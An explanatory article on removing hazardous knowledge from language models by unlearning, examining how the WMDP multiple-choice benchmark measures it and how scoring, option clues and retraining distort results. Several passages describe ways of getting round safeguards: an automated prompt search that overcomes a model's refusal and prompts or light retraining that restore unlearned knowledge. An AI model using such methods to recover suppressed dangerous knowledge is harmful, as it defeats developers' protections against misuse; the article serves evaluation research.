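# Testing whether a dangerous skill has been removed from a language model: multiple-choice questions and performance-based assessments

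## What do unlearning benchmarks measure?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities and keeps the rest. Large language models need it because developers train them on a large share of the public internet, which includes private details, copyrighted books and some material that could help a person make a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers can remove such text before training, which is called data filtering. Once a model exists, though, training a replacement without that text is very expensive. Unlearning is an attempt to get a similar effect by adjusting the existing model.

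Much unlearning research concerns privacy or copyright, where someone can identify the documents to remove. Hazardous knowledge is harder to target. A developer who worries about biological weapons is concerned that the model could help someone make one, much more than that it could recite a particular journal article, and nobody can test this by having people try the real thing. Researchers therefore rely on a proxy, usually a multiple-choice test with four options per question. If a model's accuracy falls to about 25%, the level expected from guessing, while its score on a general exam holds steady, researchers usually count the unlearning as a success. Whether the model has also stopped being useful to someone attempting a dangerous procedure depends on what the test measures and how closely that matches what the procedure requires.

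### How unlearning works

An unlearning method starts from two collections of text. The forget set holds the material that the developer wants the model to lose, and the retain set stands for everything the model should keep. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the task as one optimisation problem, in which training looks for the model parameters θ that minimise

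forget loss(θ; forget set) + λ × retain loss(θ; retain set).

A loss is a number that training reduces. The forget loss falls as the model's behaviour on the forget set moves away from what it was (or towards a refusal), and the retain loss falls as the model better preserves its old behaviour on the retain set. The weight λ sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss. If λ is zero, nothing protects the rest of the model from damage, and if it is very large, training hardly changes the model at all. *Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sets a goal for the two losses together that is easier to state than to reach. The model should give low probability to the answers in the forget set and to paraphrases of them, while its outputs on all other inputs stay close to the original's. Paraphrases matter because a model that has lost only one wording of a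 fact can still express it in others.

Fan and colleagues sort twelve recent methods into three families by how their forget loss works. Divergence-driven methods, such as negative preference optimisation (NPO), push the model's output probabilities on the forget set away from those of the original model. Representation methods, such as representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), scramble the model's internal activations, the numbers passed from layer to layer, when it processes text like that in the forget set. Rejection-based methods train the model to decline questions on the subject or to answer as someone ignorant of it would. Erasing via language modeling (ELM), for example, trains the model to imitate the original model's outputs when prompted to act as a novice.

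The details of NPO show how easily the forget term can get out of hand. The bluntest way to push outputs away from the original is gradient ascent, which is ordinary training run backwards: each step makes the forget-set text less probable. Nothing in that objective says when to stop, and the model often collapses. For a prompt x and an unwanted answer y, NPO uses the loss

−(2/β) · log σ(−β · log[π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]),

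averaged over the forget set. Here π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π_ref is the probability that the original model gave to it, σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. When π_θ has dropped far below π_ref, the expression approaches zero and the push fades.

### The WMDP test

Most researchers test for hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it. Governments and AI companies were already testing models for dangerous capabilities, but their tests were private and covered only a few specific routes to misuse. Li and colleagues wanted a test that anyone could run, both to measure how much hazardous knowledge a model has and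 to give researchers a target for unlearning methods.

The questions are based on an idea of what an attacker would need to know. The biology categories include dual-use virology and viral vector research. The cybersecurity questions follow the stages of an attack, from reconnaissance to what happens after a break-in. More than half of them concern one stage, finding vulnerabilities and preparing an attack, and these often require reading a piece of code or a record of network traffic. The chemistry questions range from procurement to deployment, though nearly a third cover general knowledge about the compounds. Experts removed questions they judged too sensitive to publish, so the test covers knowledge close to the most dangerous material but not that material itself.

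Suppose a harmless multiple-choice question asks which ingredient makes bread dough rise, with the options A. salt, B. yeast, C. oil and D. butter. The testing software gives the model the question, the four options and the word "Answer:", with no worked examples. The model then assigns a score, called a logit, to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software compares the logits of just four tokens, the letters A, B, C and D, and records the highest as the model's answer, so the model doesn't write anything. A higher logit always means a higher probability, so the recorded answer is the most probable of the four letters. The software records a letter even if the most probable next token overall was the start of a refusal or of gibberish. This is one of several reasons a score can change when the model's knowledge hasn't.

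Published work uses two sizes of the test, and results on one are not exactly comparable with results on the other. At the launch in March 2024, the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that led the release, listed 4,157 questions on its web page *The WMDP Benchmark*: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. The version now in use has 3,668: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark*, from later in 2024, already gives this smaller total. Nearly all of the 489 questions removed were on biology (247) or cybersecurity (238).

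### The result of 2024

Li and colleagues aim for a model that can no longer answer queries about hazardous knowledge but can still answer harmless ones. They "operationalize this as reducing a model's QA accuracy on WMDP" (QA is question answering) while keeping its scores on general benchmarks steady. Their method was the first to do this convincingly, and later work followed its approach.

The team took the biology forget set from the scientific papers it had used to write the biology questions, and the cybersecurity forget set from documents on GitHub. The method had no access to the test questions, so it could not lower the score by teaching the model which answer letters to avoid. The biology test is still close to the training material because they share source papers, but the team reports that scores also fell on a private set of more hazardous questions. The retain set consisted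 of Wikipedia articles. The team had also assembled collections of harmless biology and computer science texts, but found that a retain set too similar to the forget set tended to reteach the model what it had just lost.

RMU first draws a random direction u in the space of the model's activations and keeps it fixed. For every token of forget-set text, the forget loss is the squared distance between the activations at one chosen layer and c · u, where c is a constant that sets how large the activations should become. The retain loss is the squared distance between the changed model's activations on the Wikipedia text and those of a frozen copy of the original model. Training updates only three layers. After a couple of hundred steps, the activations on hazardous text are so large that the later layers process them poorly, while the activations on ordinary text have barely changed.

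RMU was first released as CUT, with a somewhat different design. CUT steered the model's activations on hazardous text in a direction meant to resemble a novice's. When Li and colleagues analyzed the method, they found that the direction contributed nothing and that the whole effect came from making the activations larger. They therefore replaced the novice direction with a random one and renamed the method RMU. This suggests that the method disrupts the model's handling of a topic rather than finding and deleting particular facts. Li and colleagues themselves write that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

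The best-known result is for Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. In the paper's first release, which used the longer question set, CUT lowered the model's accuracy from 65.5% to 29.3% on biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% on cybersecurity. Its score on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a general multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects, fell from 58.5% to 57.0%. The current version of the paper gives slightly different figures for Zephyr-7B and adds two larger models.

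| Model and method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CUT (first release) | 65.5% → 29.3% | 42.9% → 24.9% | 58.5% → 57.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU (current version) | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B, RMU | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, RMU | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

The paper also tested three older unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B. LLMU left biology at 59.5% but lowered MMLU to 44.7%. Selective synaptic dampening brought biology down to 50.2% and MMLU to 40.7%. Compared with these results, losing one or two points of general knowledge was a considerable advance.

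If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly among four options on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. On this crude assumption, the table's first-release figures mean that Zephyr-7B went from knowing 54% of the biology answers to about 6%, and from 24% of the cybersecurity answers to none. The cybersecurity result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model knew few of those answers to begin with. All three biology scores after RMU, though "near chance", are above the range of roughly 22.6% to 27.4% that blind guessing at 1,273 questions would produce in 95% of attempts.

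The steady MMLU average also hides some damage. Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell from 52.4% to 25.9% on MMLU's virology questions and from 65.0% to 45.0% on computer security, but only by about five points on college biology and about one on college computer science. Because MMLU covers dozens of subjects, a model can lose all its ability in one of them with little change in its average. Li and colleagues report the lost accuracy as a shortcoming, and it is a problem for a developer who wants to keep legitimate virologists as customers.

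The WMDP paper also tested whether the knowledge was still inside the model but failed to reach the output. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on half of the questions to read the right answer off the model's activations, did only slightly better than chance on the other half at every layer. But retraining an unlearned model (Mistral-7B, the base on which Zephyr was built) on the cybersecurity forget set restored its score on the cybersecurity questions. The paper concludes that the method does not protect a model whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. Both experiments used WMDP questions, so they too measure only the choice among four listed answers.

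### The same yardstick in 2026

The models in the table are old by now, but the test is still in use. In a paper for a conference in February 2027, Fan and colleagues survey twelve unlearning methods and call WMDP the most popular of the six benchmarks on which those methods had been tried. Part of its appeal is that it tests what a model learned in its ordinary training. TOFU, which uses biographies of invented authors, and MUSE, which uses news articles and books, require researchers to first train the model on the material it will then have to forget, and this extra training harms the model's general abilities.

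In Fan and colleagues' survey, seven of the twelve methods had been tested on WMDP, all using multiple-choice accuracy as evidence of forgetting rather than answers in the model's own words. Fan and colleagues regard this as a gap and set out to fill it, but they also report the usual WMDP and MMLU accuracies. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NPO and RMU leave WMDP accuracy at 28% and 27%, and MMLU accuracy at 46% and 60%, respectively. The two methods barely differ on WMDP, but RMU scores 14 points higher on MMLU.

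Other recent papers also measure unlearning with WMDP. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026) uses accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions as its main measure and MMLU to check general knowledge. Before any conversation begins, the Llama model scores 66.9% on biology without unlearning, 24.9% after NPO and 26.9% after RMU. Pan and Wang use the two low scores as the baseline for testing whether knowledge comes back. Yang and colleagues use WMDP as one of three benchmarks to compare their new method with earlier ones.

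The WMDP questions can also measure refusals instead of accuracy. *ICCU*, by the same two researchers (Pan and Wang, 2026), describes a system that leaves the model's parameters alone and screens incoming queries against a list of written rules. Pan and Wang gave it the WMDP questions and counted refusals. With the model Qwen3-14B, the system refused 96% of the biology questions and 3.3% of the MMLU questions. That is a good result for a filter, but it measures whether the system recognises a topic. The model keeps all its knowledge, and without the filter its accuracy on the test would be unchanged.

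### Knowledge and procedural competence

To understand what a model has lost when its score drops to 25%, it helps to separate four things that people usually group together as "knowing how". Baking a loaf of bread can illustrate them.

Recalling that water much above 60°C kills yeast is harder than choosing that answer from a list of four temperatures, since anyone who has used a fridge and an oven can rule out 4°C and suspect that 200°C is a filler option. Planning a loaf is a different kind of task. The baker has to settle on quantities, put the steps in order, allow time for the dough to rise twice before lunch, and notice that the recipe assumes a larger tin than the one they have. Baking the loaf also involves dealing with problems as they arise. If the dough has not risen after two hours, the yeast may be dead, the kitchen may be cold, or somebody may have doubled the salt. The baker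 has to find out which, perhaps starting by testing a pinch of the yeast in warm sugared water, and decide whether to wait or begin again.

Planning and baking together can be called procedural competence, which is the ability to complete a task with many steps, including finding and correcting errors along the way. A language model cannot do a physical task itself, so it would show this competence by guiding a person who describes what has gone wrong. In computer security, the model can do more of the work itself by running commands and reading the results. Both kinds of task differ from a quiz because the model must work out what went wrong, such as why the dough is flat, without four answers to choose from, and because an early mistake can spoil the later steps.

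Knowing facts about a task and being able to do it are overlapping but different abilities. Many people bake well without knowing the temperature at which yeast dies, because they never get close to it. A food-science student might answer every question correctly and still bake an inedible loaf. Facts still matter in practice, because a baker who knows nothing about yeast will struggle to fix a loaf that fails to rise, and beginners depend more on being told things than experienced bakers do. A large loss of factual knowledge should therefore count as some evidence that a model has lost practical ability. How much is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between a task that depends on one obscure fact and a task made up of many ordinary steps.

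WMDP tests whether a model can choose the correct answer from a list. Li and colleagues point out that the biology set covers laboratory troubleshooting, which they count as a kind of tacit knowledge, but even in those questions the right diagnosis is printed among the options. Their abstract calls the benchmark a "proxy measurement of hazardous knowledge", but Fan and colleagues speak of "capability removal" when describing the same test. That term assumes that a model which cannot pick out the correct answer about a step will also be unable to supply that step, in its own words and at the right moment, to someone who needs it.

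## What besides knowledge moves a multiple-choice score?

A model's WMDP score can fall while its knowledge stays the same, and a model that never had the knowledge can score well above the 25% expected from guessing. The scoring rule, the wording of the options and the choice of questions all affect the score. Some of these factors make unlearning look better than it is and others make it look worse, so a score near chance needs some interpretation.

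### Letter scoring and text scoring

Li and colleagues score WMDP by comparing the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, set this letter rule beside a text rule that they consider just as reasonable. Under the letter rule, the model's answer is the letter ℓ with the highest value of

P(ℓ | question and its four options).

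Under the text rule, it is the option a with the highest value of

(1/n) · log P(a | question alone),

where n is the number of tokens in the option's text. Every extra token makes log P(a) more negative, so without the division by n long answers would nearly always lose to short ones. The text rule also takes the list of options away. The model sees only the question, and the software calculates how probable each of the four answers would be as a continuation of it.

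An invented example shows how the rules can disagree. A question asks which gas makes bread dough rise, and an unlearned model produces these probabilities:

| Option | Probability of the letter | Probability of each token in the text | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. nitrogen | 0.30 | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| B. carbon dioxide | 0.21 | 0.10, then 0.90 | −1.20 |
| C. oxygen | 0.26 | 0.20 | −1.61 |
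| D. hydrogen | 0.19 | 0.02 | −3.91 |

The letter rule gives the wrong answer, nitrogen. The four letters have similar probabilities, so a researcher would probably conclude that the model is guessing. The text rule gives the correct answer, carbon dioxide, partly because "dioxide" is easy to predict after "carbon". "Carbon" is not a very probable first word, but "dioxide" raises the average. If the researcher compared the probabilities of whole answers without dividing by length, oxygen would have the highest probability, at 0.20 compared with 0.09 for carbon dioxide.

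Smaller scoring choices also matter. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) add the scores of tokens that stand for the same letter, such as "A" and "a", before choosing the model's answer. If "B" has a probability of 0.30, "A" 0.25, "a" 0.15 and "b" 0.05, the most probable single token is "B", but the combined probability is 0.40 for A and 0.35 for B. They saw many cases in which this step changed the model's top answer.

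The same paper reports a much larger disagreement between letter and text measures. Easley and Farquhar measured letter accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions and also cross-entropy on written reference answers, which rises as the model gives those answers less probability. They compared their own method with RMU and with gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. On Gemma 2 9B, gradient difference lowered letter accuracy by only 1.1 points but raised cross-entropy by 35.5, while RMU lowered letter accuracy by 24 points and raised cross-entropy by 1.7. The two measures therefore rank the methods in opposite order, and neither is obviously the right one. A rise of 35.5 probably means that the model's writing on the subject has collapsed, which is different from the model having forgotten the subject.

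### Choosing, ranking and generating

Feng and colleagues studied the effect of format more systematically. They tested three versions of Zephyr-7B (the original, one after RMU and one after NPO) on the first 100 questions from each of WMDP's three subjects. They defined success in three ways. In the choosing task, the correct letter had to be more probable than the other three letters. In the ranking task, it had to be the most probable of the roughly 32,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary. In the generating task, the model had to write out the text of the correct answer.

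For each question, the team searched for the shortest added text that would make the model answer correctly, and counted a success if that text was shorter than a limit they had set for the task. The table gives these success rates rather than ordinary accuracies. They are relative to the original model and cover the subjects each method targeted.

| Method | Choosing a letter | Ranking it over the whole vocabulary | Generating the answer |
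|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | slightly lower | much lower | lower |
| NPO | slightly lower | much lower | higher |

Both methods appear to have done little on the choosing task but to have worked well on the ranking task. On the generating task, RMU still looks like an improvement, while NPO seems to have made the model more likely to supply the answer.

A plausible explanation for the difference between choosing and ranking is that, after unlearning, a model may respond to a hazardous question with nonsense or the start of an unrelated sentence. None of the four answer letters then ranks near the top of the vocabulary, but their order relative to one another can stay the same. In that case, the ranking task measures the breakdown in output, and only the choosing task reflects the model's remaining preference among the answers.

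However, the choosing result is weaker evidence of surviving knowledge than it seems, because the search for added text used the right answer to each question. Identifying one of four letters takes only two bits of information, and a single token from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 15. A few tokens tailored to a question could therefore very likely push most models to the right letter, whether or not they have the knowledge. Getting a model to write out a whole answer this way is harder, so the generating task deserves more weight.

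Even within the generating task, two measures lead to different conclusions about NPO. Alongside the success rates, Feng and colleagues report the length of the answer divided by the length of the shortest text that produces it. A higher ratio means the answer is easier to extract. On biology, the median ratio was 2.50 for the original model, 1.25 after RMU and 1.58 after NPO, so by this measure NPO did make the answers harder to extract. On the chemistry questions, which neither method had targeted, RMU left the choosing and ranking results roughly unchanged while NPO lowered them, so part of NPO's effect is general damage.

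These experiments cover two unlearning methods, one base model and 100 questions per subject. They are too limited to settle which method is better, but they show that the answer can depend on the format.

### Answering without the knowledge

Multiple-choice questions often contain clues to their answers. This was a particular concern for O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) in *Deep Ignorance*, because they had trained models from scratch on data without hazardous biology and wanted to know whether the models were ignorant of it. They found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, nearly twice the chance level.

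To find the questions responsible, they gave three language models only the four answer options for each question. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Memorization of the published test cannot easily explain Llama 3.3's score, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP appeared. All three models got the same 405 questions right, which is 32% of the set. If their correct answers had been independent, the overlap would have been about 180. The team removed the 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a shortcut-resistant subset.

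O'Brien and colleagues also made a fill-in version, which uses the text rule. The model sees the question without the options, and the software compares the length-corrected probability of each answer. This cannot work for questions such as "which of the following is the most...?" or for options such as "both A and C". They used OpenAI's o3 model to identify 197 such questions and dropped them, which left 1,076.

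Scores fall sharply on both versions, for the team's own 6.9-billion-parameter models and for other small open models:

| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 shortcut-resistant | 1,076 fill-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own model, unfiltered data | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Own model, strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | near chance |
| Own model, weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | near chance |
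| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6% | 87.2% | 61.4% | 49.8% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.0% | 79.5% | 52.4% | 36.2% |

Llama 3.1 scores 26 points lower on the fill-in version than on the full test. It also loses its lead over Tulu-3, so changing the format affects the ranking of ordinary models as well as unlearned ones.

The word "shortcut" only partly describes these 405 questions. If one option reads "yeast ferments sugar and releases carbon dioxide, which the gluten traps" and the other three are false statements about baking, anyone who knows about bread can pick out the true statement without seeing the question. That takes knowledge as well as test-taking skill. The strong filter lowered scores by 24 points on the shortcut questions and only 8.5 on the resistant ones. If clues such as length had been enough to answer the shortcut questions, filtering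 should hardly have affected those scores. The resistant subset is a harder test, but the team probably discarded some good questions in making it.

The fill-in version has a different weakness. The unfiltered model scores only 36%, 11 points above chance, so a filter or an unlearning method can lower the score to chance without removing much knowledge. A model can also contain the relevant knowledge but assign the correct answer a low probability because its own output would be worded differently.

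The filtered models also approximate real ignorance, because most of the hazardous material was left out of their training data. They still score about 40% on the full test. Some hazardous text may have got past the filter, and the models have ordinary biology knowledge, but much of the excess over 25% probably comes from clues that need no special knowledge. For example, a student who knew no virology would still notice that one option was longer and more careful than the others. Pan and Wang's unlearned models scored only about 25% on the biology questions. A model that cannot use even these clues has probably lost something besides the hazardous facts, perhaps the ability to handle any text that resembles the forget set.

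O'Brien and colleagues checked whether their filtered models scored low only because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions in training. They trained both the unfiltered and the weakly filtered model on nearly 99,000 documents of such questions, screened to remove hazardous biology. Both models gained about two points on the resistant subset and the gap between them stayed at about ten points, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the lower scores.

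In the same study, the team mixed deliberately false biology texts into the training of filtered models. They expected this to reduce the models' knowledge, but it often raised their scores, which is harder to explain if the score measures knowledge. They suspect that the false texts made the models more sensitive to biological concepts, and so better at exploiting clues in the tests.

TOFU, a test about invented authors, has the same problem as WMDP. Easley and Farquhar found that Gemma 2 9B scored above 63% on multiple-choice questions about these authors before it had learned anything about them. In one question about how an author draws on her Chilean background, five of the six options concern Italy, Japan, Egypt, Russia or Australia, so the answer is easy to guess. Easley and Farquhar removed all such questions before running their tests.

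### When a lost score comes back

If a method has removed knowledge, the score should stay down when the model undergoes a little unrelated training. Feng and colleagues quote a result from Jakub Łucki and colleagues in which the score rose again. A model scored 64.4% on WMDP biology before unlearning with RMU and 29.9% afterward. Very slight retraining on harmless material raised the score to 62.4%, recovering 94% of the loss. Others have read this as proof that the model still had the knowledge after unlearning.

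Feng and colleagues object that a recovery test can put new information into the model, in which case a higher score afterwards does not show that the old information survived. They trained Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU's fictional authors were invented, on multiple-choice questions about some of those authors. Its accuracy rose on held-out questions, although it had no prior knowledge to recover. A likely reason is a fault that Easley and Farquhar found in TOFU. The wrong options have a recognisable style, which a model can learn to spot from a few hundred examples.

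They make a similar argument about prompts. A specially prepared prompt can bring an unlearned model's accuracy at picking the correct letter on biology questions back to about 55%. Identifying one option in four takes two bits, so the correct answers amount to roughly 1,300 questions × 2 bits × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. They estimate that the prompt can carry about 1,500 bits, so it could in principle contain those answers itself.

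That calculation shows only that there is room. The prompt was prepared using fewer than ten questions, so the answers to the other 1,260 or so must have had another source. Feng and colleagues made a small model memorise the test, used it to help prepare a prompt, and gave that prompt to the original model, which had not memorised it. Accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prompt may have carried answers from the memorising model, or it may have made the original model better at multiple-choice questions in general. Preparing a prompt in the same way with a model that had not memorised the test would help to separate these explanations.

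Reteaching cannot easily account for the whole rise from 29.9% to 62.4%, because slight retraining on harmless material did not supply hundreds of answers about biology. The retraining could have restored some test-taking skill, but always picking the longest option scores 46%, and much larger models that saw only the options scored 55% at most. Some of the recovery almost certainly came from knowledge that RMU had left in place.

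A control experiment can measure the teaching effect directly. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) gave the same retraining to several unlearned models and to a model that had never seen the forget set. On TOFU, the average probability of the correct answer rose by 0.05 for the model that had never seen the forget set, 0.47 for the NPO model and 0.67 for the RMU model. Teaching therefore explains about a tenth or less of these unlearned models' gains here. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models provide a similar control for biology. Harmless retraining left their scores unchanged but quickly undid a method that suppresses knowledge after training.

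An unlearned model may still recover less than its letter score suggests. When Feng and colleagues retrained unlearned models, letter accuracy returned to about its old level, but accuracy under the text rule did not, particularly after NPO. With a prepared prompt, letter accuracy on biology reached 53.9%, while accuracy on the answer's text reached only 26.3%. The paper describes this second measure as a text-based score in one place and as open-ended generation in another. A score of 26.3% is about chance if there were four answers to compare, but it would be a considerable success if the model wrote its answers with no list to guess from.

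### Questions that the forget set does not cover

An unlearning method can only target what its forget set contains. Hu and colleagues checked how well the published forget sets cover WMDP. They took the words of seven or more characters from each correct answer and looked for them anywhere in the corresponding forget set. At least one word turned up for 92.9% of the biology answers and 46.1% of the cybersecurity answers.

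Many of these matches are accidental. The team read the first five cybersecurity matches and found one in which the document taught something close to the answer. In another, a question about passwords matched a document about graphics memory because both contained the word "special". A third match rested on the word "checksum", but answering the question required working through a program step by step, which no document could have taught by rote. From this the team estimates that the forget set teaches 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions. Five cases are too few for such an exact estimate, since one success in five is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. The word search also misses answers made up only of short words or commands. The poor fit is still believable, because Easley and Farquhar independently found that many documents in the cybersecurity collection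 were copies of web pages with at most three useful sentences.

This mismatch favours blunt methods. Hu and colleagues' method changes the model's predictions for particular words in the forget set, and it lowered cybersecurity accuracy by only three to five points. RMU disrupts the model's processing of the whole subject and lowers the score much further, both on questions the forget set covers and on those it doesn't. The team has an interest in this explanation because it excuses a weak result, but their reasoning is sound. A larger drop can mean that a method removed more of the targeted knowledge or that it did more damage to surrounding knowledge. A developer who wants a model to lose the whole subject would reasonably keep the test and blame the forget set for the mismatch.

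Some WMDP questions should survive unlearning, because they are harmless. Easley and Farquhar had people rate a sample of 128 cybersecurity questions and judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge. One asks which command changes the permissions of a file, another which program compresses files. Gemma 2 9B started with 58% accuracy. If it guessed on the 108 hazardous questions and kept its 58% on the harmless ones, it would score

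(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 ≈ 30%.

It would score 37% if it answered all the harmless questions correctly, which is possible because they tend to be easy. Their own method also ended at 37%, though they had chosen to stop training once accuracy dropped below 38%.

The same calculation for Zephyr-7B, which started at 44%, gives 28%. RMU's 28.2% on that model is therefore about what accurate removal would produce. The 24.9% that its predecessor, CUT, reached on the longer version of the test is a little too low. The sample is small, so the true share of harmless questions could be anywhere from about 10% to 23%. Even if it is only 10%, a score of 25% is the wrong target for the cybersecurity questions.

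### Which way the faults push

| Fault | Effect on the score | How unlearning looks |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output breaks down on the subject | Falls, even if another format still brings out the knowledge | Better than it is |
| The original model barely passes the fill-in version | Reaches chance after a small loss | Better than it is |
| The method damages harmless knowledge nearby | Falls below the level that accurate removal would give | Better than it is |
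| The options contain clues | Stays above chance without the knowledge | Worse than it is |
| The test includes harmless questions | Should stay near 30% on cybersecurity | Worse than it is |
| The forget set does not cover the question | Stays up | Worse than it is |
| A recovery test teaches the answers | Rises | Worse than it is |
| The researcher changes how to count letters or correct for length | Moves either way | Either |

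When a developer is deciding whether to release a model, the most serious faults in a test are those that make unlearning look more effective than it is, because they may lead the developer to release a model that can still help with something dangerous. Faults that make unlearning look less effective than it is create extra work for the developer.

Feng and colleagues propose two principles for better tests. The first, minimal information injection, is that a test should give the model as little new information as possible, and they suggest that researchers state a budget for how much an attack may add. The second, downstream task awareness, is that a test should match how people will use the model, including for writing. For the second principle, they recommend a table of leakage across formats, showing each unlearned model's success rates when it chooses a letter, ranks a letter against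 the whole vocabulary, and generates an answer. They would count the removal as a failure if forgotten material came out in any format.

Such a table would reveal when a model can't choose the right letter but can still write the answer. It would be less help in finding faults in the content. The question about file permissions is harmless whether the model chooses an answer or writes one, and no column would cover a topic missing from the forget set.

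## Can a model score at chance and keep a dangerous procedure?

People usually find it easier to pick an answer from a list than to supply one. If the same is true of language models, a model that fails a multiple-choice test should also fail at anything harder. This is the best argument for using a cheap multiple-choice test instead of an expensive performance-based assessment.

### The case for trusting a low score

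Suppose a procedure needs ten facts, and a model can always recognise a fact it can supply. A model that recognises none of the ten can supply none of them, and anyone relying on it is stuck at the first step. Partial losses also greatly reduce the chance of completing the procedure, because the success rates for each step multiply. In an invented example, a model that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time, independently, completes the whole procedure 35% of the time. At 50% per step, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts.

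There is some evidence that seeing the options helps, since the ordinary models that O'Brien and colleagues tested scored much lower on WMDP's biology questions without them. But the argument is weaker if the person can tell when a step has failed and ask the model again. With three independent attempts at each step, a 50% chance per step becomes 87.5%, and the chance of finishing all ten steps rises from 0.1% to 26%. A model with patchy knowledge could therefore still be useful to someone who can notice and report errors.

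A model might also be able to produce something that it cannot recognise. Language models learn text in sequence, so a model could perhaps continue a recipe from its opening lines and still fail a question about one of the temperatures in it. Similarly, many people can sing a whole verse but could not say which word comes ninth. Tests with written answers could measure how often unlearned models behave this way.

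Li and colleagues rely on a cautious version of the recognition argument, in which knowledge is necessary for the dangerous skill but not sufficient. They write that a model with a low WMDP score likely lacks the knowledge it would need to help with malicious use. In their view, a high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into the right sequence of steps.

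A low score is reassuring only if the public questions are a good proxy for the more sensitive knowledge that the test leaves out. Li and colleagues chose questions about knowledge that is a precursor, a neighbour or a component of the hazardous material. Components fit the recognition argument best. A cyberweapon has several working parts, and a model that knows nothing about the parts should struggle to design the whole. Neighbours are weaker evidence because a model could lose the neighbouring knowledge and keep the hazardous knowledge. A low score on neighbouring questions is therefore informative only if unlearning removes both together.

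### The check on withheld questions

Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions from the public set because the questions contained sensitive information. They tested Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B on these questions before and after unlearning with CUT, the predecessor of RMU, and scored the answer letters in the usual way. Each model's accuracy on the withheld questions was similar to its accuracy on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

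This is useful evidence that CUT affected the more hazardous material as well as the milder public material. But the sample is small: blind guessing at 122 questions gives a score between about 17% and 33% in 95% of attempts. The check would reveal a large amount of surviving knowledge but could easily miss a modest amount.

A larger sample would still provide the same kind of evidence, because the withheld questions differ from the public ones in content but share their format and scoring rule. If CUT disrupted the model's choice of letters whenever a question mentioned viruses, both scores would fall regardless of what the model still knew. Both would also fall if the model could no longer choose an answer but could still write one. If the two scores agree, the public questions probably cover the subject well, but neither set tests whether the model can write out a procedure.

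The paper nevertheless cites this check as an empirical demonstration that models with lower WMDP scores are less capable of malicious use. A set of 122 multiple-choice questions cannot support that claim. Showing it would require comparing WMDP scores with performance on a different kind of task.

In one experiment, the paper does test the models' written answers, but on only two questions, one on biology and one on cybersecurity. Li and colleagues reworded both so that the original Yi-34B refused to answer, then ran an automated search for a prompt that would overcome the refusal. The search succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500. This agrees with the multiple-choice results, but two questions are far too few to estimate how often the model would fail.

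### What an average can hide

Even if every question measured knowledge perfectly, an average near chance would not mean that the model was near chance on every topic. WMDP's biology set has 1,273 questions. Suppose that 60 of them concern a single procedure (the number is invented), and that an unlearned model knows all 60 answers and guesses blindly at the other 1,213. Its expected score is

(60 + 0.25 × 1,213) / 1,273 ≈ 28.5%.

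That is lower than the 29.9% that Łucki and colleagues reported for a model after RMU. A model that had kept everything the test covers about this procedure would therefore look slightly better than a published example of unlearning.

Guessed scores on this test have a standard error of about 1.2 points, which is roughly how far they typically fall from 25%. A score of 28.5% is nearly three standard errors above chance, so a careful researcher would conclude that the model was not just guessing blindly. But the researcher could not tell from the average what else it was doing. A model with a 28.5% chance of answering each question correctly would get the same score and be almost useless for the procedure. A model that knew nothing but picked up a few clues from the wording of the options might also get that score.

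Reporting scores by topic would help if the 60 questions all fell under one topic. In the first release of WMDP, the dual-use virology category had 240 questions. A model that could answer 60 of these and guessed the rest would score about 44% in that category, far higher than guessing alone would produce. But a real procedure would probably span several categories. Li and colleagues describe biological misuse as a chain from an initial idea through design, building and testing, and they wrote questions for different parts of it. If the 60 questions were spread evenly over the six biology categories, a category of 240 would contain ten of them. The model would score about 28% there, well within the range of guessing.

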